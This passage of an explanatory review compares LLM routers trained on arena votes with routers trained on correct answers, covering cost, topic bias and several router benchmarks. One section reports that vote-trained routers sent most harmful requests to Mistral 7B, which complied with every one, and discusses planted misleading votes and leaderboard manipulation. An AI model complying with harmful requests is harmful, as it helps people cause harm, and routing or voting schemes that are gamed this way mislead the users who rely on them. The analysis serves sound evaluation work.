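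Singh and colleagues' proposals don't address this harm. If every developer had to publish all its scores and every model got the same number of votes, a developer could still train its models to please voters. If all developers did this equally well, the extra appeal would cancel out when a router compared their models, but it doesn't when some developers have far more arena data than others.

### Manipulated votes and narrow leads

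Singh and colleagues cite work by other researchers showing that voters who want to move a model up or down the leaderboard can, at low cost, work out which anonymous model wrote an answer and vote for the one they favour. Singh and colleagues did not look for manipulation themselves and had no access to the raw votes needed to do so. They warn that the organisers tell developers when a model's test begins and what its code name is, which could make manipulation easier.

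A small number of votes, honest or not, can change close rankings. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, about 35 additional wins would raise its score by four points, which is the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 on the November 2026 leaderboard. For a model with 100,000 votes, the same change would take more than 1,100 additional wins.

A change of four points could reverse two models' ranks, but it would hardly affect a router that weighs a model's lead against its price. A router that always picks the model with the highest coefficient might switch models, but users would lose little because the two are almost equally popular.

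Narrow topics are a greater risk. P2L's 1.5 million training votes would include about 9,000 on SQL, or roughly 140 per model. A small group of voters who all asked about SQL and favoured the same model could change the router's choice on such prompts without visibly affecting the overall ranking. A few honest enthusiasts with the same taste would have the same effect.

The arena's reported defences include programs that detect malicious users, a test to keep out bots and limits on votes from a single internet address. The organisers also remove duplicate prompts and battles with suspicious voting patterns before they publish data. Developers who train on the published votes benefit from this filtering, but without the raw records they can't check how much manipulation it missed or whether it also removed honest votes from people with unusual interests.

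## What vote-trained routers choose in independent tests

A good router should send simple prompts to the weaker, cheaper model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested whether RouteLLM's routers do so, using a collection of prompts called DSC, for "diverse, simple, and categorized". They call a prompt simple if the weak model answers it as well as the strong one, so sending it to the strong model wastes money.

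The easiest prompts in DSC are 50 arithmetic problems with a single operation and 50 short programming exercises based on the first chapters of a C textbook. DSC also contains 1,000 arithmetic word problems, 540 problems that the practice site LeetCode rates as easy, 200 short factual questions, and translation requests and other real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also includes MT-Bench, broken down by topic.

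Kassem and colleagues tested three of RouteLLM's four predictors, in versions that had learned from both arena votes and GPT-4's judge labels. GPT-4o was the strong model, and Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. One chooses between Llama 3 8B and 70B, the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the percentages of prompts that each router sent to its strong model:

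| Prompts | Matrix factorization | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Random | Bedrock, Llama models | Bedrock, Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Simple code | 100 | 100 | 92.0 | 57.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Easy LeetCode | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 51.0 | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| Translation | 100 | 93.8 | 97.9 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| MT-Bench maths | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
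| MT-Bench code | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MT-Bench writing | 20.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 |

The matrix factorization router sent every arithmetic problem and all but one of the LeetCode problems to GPT-4o, but only a fifth of the writing prompts. The MT-Bench figures are rough because each topic has only 20 questions.

Such choices are expensive. Elbakoury and colleagues give a formula for how many times cheaper routing is than always calling the strong model, where ρ is the price ratio between the models and φ the share of prompts sent to the strong one:

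$$R=\frac{\rho}{\varphi\rho+(1-\varphi)}$$

Suppose the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one and only 5% of a company's prompts need it. Compared with sending every prompt to the strong model, a perfect router would cut the bill by a factor of 11.4. If another 45% of the prompts are simple code and the router sends those to the strong model too, the factor drops to 1.9.

### Topic or difficulty

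Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers route prompts by topic rather than difficulty. In their most direct test of this, they took prompts on subjects such as writing and role-play that the router had sent to the weak model, and added words associated with maths or programming. The router sent 98% of the altered prompts to the strong model. A few extra words can hardly have made nearly all of them too hard for the weak model.

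The choice of threshold can't explain why the matrix factorization router treated sums and writing prompts so differently. The router scored all the sums above the default threshold and 16 of the 20 writing prompts below it, so no threshold would send those 16 prompts to GPT-4o and the sums to the weak model. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of MT-Bench maths questions that went to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero, but role-play prompts also moved to the weak model.

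The threshold matters for the claim that routers don't account for difficulty. At the default setting, practically all the maths prompts went to GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether the router ranked hard problems above easy ones. Testing that would require a threshold that splits the maths prompts between the models. RouteLLM's results on GSM8K suggest that routers trained with judge labels respond to difficulty to some extent. Those routers beat random routing and the vote-only versions did not, on a test made up entirely of maths, where recognising the topic doesn't help.

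DSC's results also depend on the assumption that the weak models answer these prompts as well as the strong ones. Kassem and colleagues say they made sure of this, but they publish no scores for the weak models' answers. The assumption is safe for one-step sums but less safe for the 540 programming problems, on which GPT-4o may well beat a model with seven or eight billion parameters.

Unfamiliar prompts are an unlikely explanation. The researchers used Ong and colleagues' measure of similarity and found that DSC's simpler prompts were closer to the routers' training data than the prompts in MT-Bench, the test on which RouteLLM had done best.

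The training data may instead have contained too few easy maths prompts. Visitors who want to test a chatbot have little reason to ask for a one-step sum, and RouteLLM's minimum prompt length would exclude many such sums. A router trained mostly on maths problems where strong models win will predict that the strong model wins on all maths. The researchers suspect such an imbalance but say that confirming it would mean sorting about 100,000 training examples by topic.

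It is also unclear whether the routers learned the pattern from voters or from GPT-4, which probably preferred its own answers to Mixtral's on most maths and programming prompts. Testing the vote-only versions of RouteLLM on DSC would help separate the two influences, but Kassem and colleagues did not test them.

The Bedrock routers favoured nearly the opposite topics, sending at least 70% of writing prompts to the strong model but at most 32% of simple code and LeetCode problems. Kassem and colleagues nevertheless see the same weakness in them, because both sent 80% of MT-Bench maths questions to the strong model. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training on votes, because the Bedrock routers choose between different models from the vote-trained routers and Amazon's training data are unknown.

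### Harmful requests and the better-guarded model

The same study includes 50 harmful requests from a standard safety test. GPT-4o, the strong model, refused all of them when they were put plainly, while Mistral 7B complied with every one. The matrix factorization router sent only 4% of the requests to GPT-4o, the BERT router sent 8%, and the Llama 3 8B router sent 48%, about the same as random routing.

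Voters' dislike of refusals could explain this. If the strong models refused a harmful request and the weak ones complied, voters would have favoured the weak ones, and the router would have learned to prefer them for such requests. Kassem and colleagues looked up the training examples most similar to each request and found a close match for 45 of the 48 that went to the weak model. They suggest that someone may have planted misleading votes, but sincere votes against refusals would have the same effect. However, they say elsewhere that the training examples near the harmful requests mostly favoured the strong model. This contradicts both explanations, so the cause remains uncertain.

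A good average score can hide a failure like this because harmful requests are rare. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which a cheap model answers 99% of requests correctly but fails on the other 1%, which are all questions about one type of drug interaction. A router that sends everything to the cheap model still meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality. They recommend setting a separate minimum for each group of prompts that matters. For groups that the strong model must handle, they prefer a fixed rule that sends those prompts to it whatever the router predicts.

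### Equally good answers and the preference for expensive models

DSC shows that RouteLLM's routers send queries to strong models when the queries don't need them. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found the same problem in many other routers and traced it to how the routers treat models that perform equally well. They define overpayment as choosing a model that is good enough when a cheaper one would have done just as well.

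On RouterBench, a set of test results for 11 models, 94.7% of prompts have equally good models at different prices, so routers often have a chance to overpay. A perfect router that always chose the cheapest of the best models would call GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the prompts. Several learned routers called it for nearly all prompts as the budget grew.

To find out why, Lai, Chen and Ye split the score that a router gives model i on prompt q into two parts:

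$$S_i(q)=\bar{S}_i+r_i(q)$$

A model's score on a prompt is its average score over all prompts plus a deviation from that average. If two models do equally well on a prompt and the deviation is as likely to be higher for one as for the other, the model with the higher average, usually the more expensive one, will score higher more than half the time.

They measured how often four kinds of router scored the expensive model above an equally good cheaper one, first with the full score and then with each part separately. The figures are percentages, and 50 would mean no preference:

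| Kind of router | Full score | Average only | Prompt-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's score) | 97.6 | 98.6 | 46.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (averages scores on similar prompts) | 78.8 | 94.8 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise ranking (learns which of two models wins) | 81.6 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Classification (predicts the best model) | 53.0 | 56.6 | 48.4 |

The preference for expensive models comes almost entirely from the averages. In a separate simulation, random errors in the scores alone produced no preference. Adding a small bonus for the more capable models raised the figure to 68–79%, depending on the benchmark, and shuffling the bonuses among the models brought it back to about 50%.

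RouteLLM and P2L resemble the pairwise routers because they learn from comparisons between two models. In ordinary pairwise training, a router learns nothing from a prompt that both models answer equally well, because neither model wins. It learns from the other prompts that the expensive model usually wins, so it also chooses that model for prompts that the cheaper one would answer just as well. The regression routers, which predict scores directly, favoured expensive models even more, so pairwise training isn't especially responsible for this preference.

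Arena votes also record ties, which can help a router learn which prompts need the strong model more. Suppose the strong model wins 12, loses 8 and ties 80 of 100 battles on easy prompts, and wins 45, loses 30 and ties 25 of 100 on hard prompts. Without the ties, its win rate is 60% on both sets, so a router would learn no difference between them. If each tie counts as half a win, the rate is 52% on the easy prompts and 57.5% on the hard ones.

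RouteLLM's labels include ties, and P2L predicts them explicitly. But voters may declare fewer ties than grading against an answer key would produce. Two correct answers to a sum tie if only correctness counts, but a voter can prefer the one with the friendlier explanation. If strong models write such explanations more often, a router trained on votes will learn to favor them on sums even when their answers are no more accurate. This could contribute to what DSC found, although nobody has tested it.

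Lai, Chen and Ye propose EquiRouter, a router that learns to prefer the better model when quality differs and the cheaper one when it doesn't. They compare routers by the lowest cost at which each matches the best single model. On RouterBench, EquiRouter did so at 89.1% of the cost of always calling that model, and the next-best router did so at 97.5%.

The rule for ties contributed little to this saving. Without it, EquiRouter's cost rose only from 89.1% to 89.3% on RouterBench and by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three benchmarks. Most of EquiRouter's advantage must therefore come from other parts of its design, such as how it represents each pair of prompt and model.

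Their experiments also included a version of RouteLLM trained on benchmark scores instead of votes, which learned to compare each candidate with the strongest model. Its best average quality on RouterBench was 80.4%, while seven routers that predict each model's performance scored between 80.3% and 80.6%. It also scored within the range of those seven on the other three benchmarks. It matched the best single model on only one of the four benchmarks, but several of the other routers did no better. RouteLLM's method therefore seems to work about as well as others when it has the same labels, so the votes are a more likely reason than the method that its vote-only versions failed on exam questions.

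### RouteLLM against routers trained on correctness

Few studies directly compare vote-trained routers with those trained on correct answers. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), researchers usually test a new router on a single benchmark against a few others, under their own conditions. The paper also lists RouteLLM among the routers that predict correctness, although the original RouteLLM predicts which answer people prefer.

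One exception is RouterArena, a public ranking of routers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, describe its 8,400 questions in 44 subject categories, which they chose with the help of a library classification system. They trained each open-source router with its own published method and data, so their RouteLLM should be one that learned from arena votes. These are its ranks next to those of six routers that learned from test results:

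| Router | Accuracy and cost | Share of possible accuracy | Cheapest correct choice | Cost relative to ideal | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIRT-BERT | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| CARROT | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| GraphRouter | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| MLP | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 11 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| RouterDC | 12 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first column ranks 12 routers and the others rank 11. It combines accuracy A with a cost score C, which is higher for cheaper routers:

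$$S=\frac{1.1\,A\,C}{0.1\,A+C}$$

This formula weights accuracy much more heavily than cost. For a router with 60% accuracy and a cost score of 0.7, doubling the price lowers S only about as much as losing half a percentage point of accuracy. A router that saves money by giving up some accuracy will therefore rank low.

RouteLLM also chooses between only two models, while MIRT-BERT can call about 20, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The second column partly corrects for this by dividing a router's accuracy by the highest accuracy its pool allows. RouteLLM ranked tenth of 11 on this measure, so it achieved a smaller share of the accuracy available to it than most routers did.

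RouteLLM ranked first for how often it picked the cheapest model that answered correctly and for how close its costs were to the ideal. In DSC, by contrast, it called GPT-4o for nearly every sum. A router that almost always calls the weak model would get the same combination of ranks. It would have low costs and many cheap correct answers on easy questions, but poor accuracy overall. It would also rank high for consistency, which measures how often a router makes the same choice after someone rephrases the question or adds typing errors. RouteLLM's ranks may therefore reflect a high threshold more than skill at recognising easy questions.

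RouterDC has almost the same profile as RouteLLM but wasn't trained on votes. In general, the routers that most often found cheap correct answers recovered the least of their possible accuracy, so votes can't be the main reason for RouteLLM's position. Lu and colleagues conclude that existing routers have learned to use large models to improve their answers but are poor at recognising when a small one would be enough.

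Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, treating it as a router because OpenAI had built one into it. GPT-5 was the most accurate entrant on easy, medium and hard questions, but it ranked only fifth once cost was included. They attribute this to its pool, which contains only OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Azure router also chose only among OpenAI models, including the GPT-5 family, and came second at a lower cost. RouterArena does not rank GPT-5 for consistency or for picking the cheapest correct model, so it shows little about what GPT-5's router has learned to select.

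In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods, including RouteLLM, on the same 21 datasets with the same 33 models. They converted their own test results into training data for the methods, so their experiment compares routing techniques but does not compare training on votes with training on correctness.

When choosing among 20 small models of similar size, the leading routers performed almost equally well. Their accuracy was close to that of a rule that uses the best model for each dataset on every question in it. Li and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of routing comes from recognising broad subjects, such as maths or programming. The routers did much worse when a question needed a particular model. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the best routers were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time.

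So routers trained on correct answers also rely heavily on topic, which means DSC's finding is not specific to votes. The labels still influence which model a router associates with each topic. For maths, that could be the model that gets the most questions right or the one whose answers people like.

In the second part of the study, which used 13 larger models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did not beat it. The commercial router OpenRouter, which used a different and larger pool, was 24.7% less accurate. To be worth using, a router therefore has to do better than the best single model, not just better than random choice.

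None of these benchmarks scored P2L. The main evidence of how it handles questions with checkable answers is still the P2L team's own LiveBench results.

### When users judge the routers' picks

On RouteJudge, the voting website by Lai and colleagues, a visitor enters a prompt and sets a budget, and each of 19 routers selects a model from a shared pool of 17. The website shows answers from the two models that the most routers selected, without the models' names. The visitor's vote counts for or against every router that selected one of the two.

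By 8 June 2026, when the site had 109 votes, RouteLLM's matrix factorization led with an Elo score of 1,278 and had won 66.7% of its decided comparisons. NIRT, a relative of MIRT, was close behind at 1,274 with a win rate of 80%. RouteLLM's similarity-weighted version was near the bottom at 1,145, with a win rate of 27.3%.

These differences could easily be due to chance. A win rate of 27.3% could mean three wins in 11 comparisons, and a router with an even chance of winning each one would win three or fewer about 11% of the time. The routers' results are also not independent, because routers that picked the same model share its wins and losses. A router that picks an unusual model gets no result unless enough other routers pick it too, even if visitors would have liked the answer.

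Matrix factorization's first place also doesn't show that training on arena votes helps. Lai and colleagues don't say which data they used to train the two RouteLLM versions. Their model pool includes models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not exist when Ong and colleagues collected their votes. The routers must either have learned about these models from other data or have treated them simply as strong or weak.

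The two rankings disagree most about MIRT, which estimates each model's ability and each prompt's difficulty. It came first on RouterArena, which is based on answer correctness, but last of 19 on RouteJudge, which is based on people's preferences. The nearest-neighbour router was 11th on RouterArena and third on RouteJudge. Across the six methods in both rankings, leaving out RouteLLM, the rank correlation is −0.14, so the two orders are practically unrelated. This would be expected if people's preferences had little to do with correctness, but the different routing pools and the small number of votes could equally explain it.

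RouteJudge could support a better test. Researchers can submit new routers, and Lai and colleagues first run each one on the prompts from past comparisons to check whether it picks the model that visitors preferred. If someone submitted two copies of the same router, one trained on arena votes and the other on correct answers, comparing their choices from the same pool would show how much the training labels matter.
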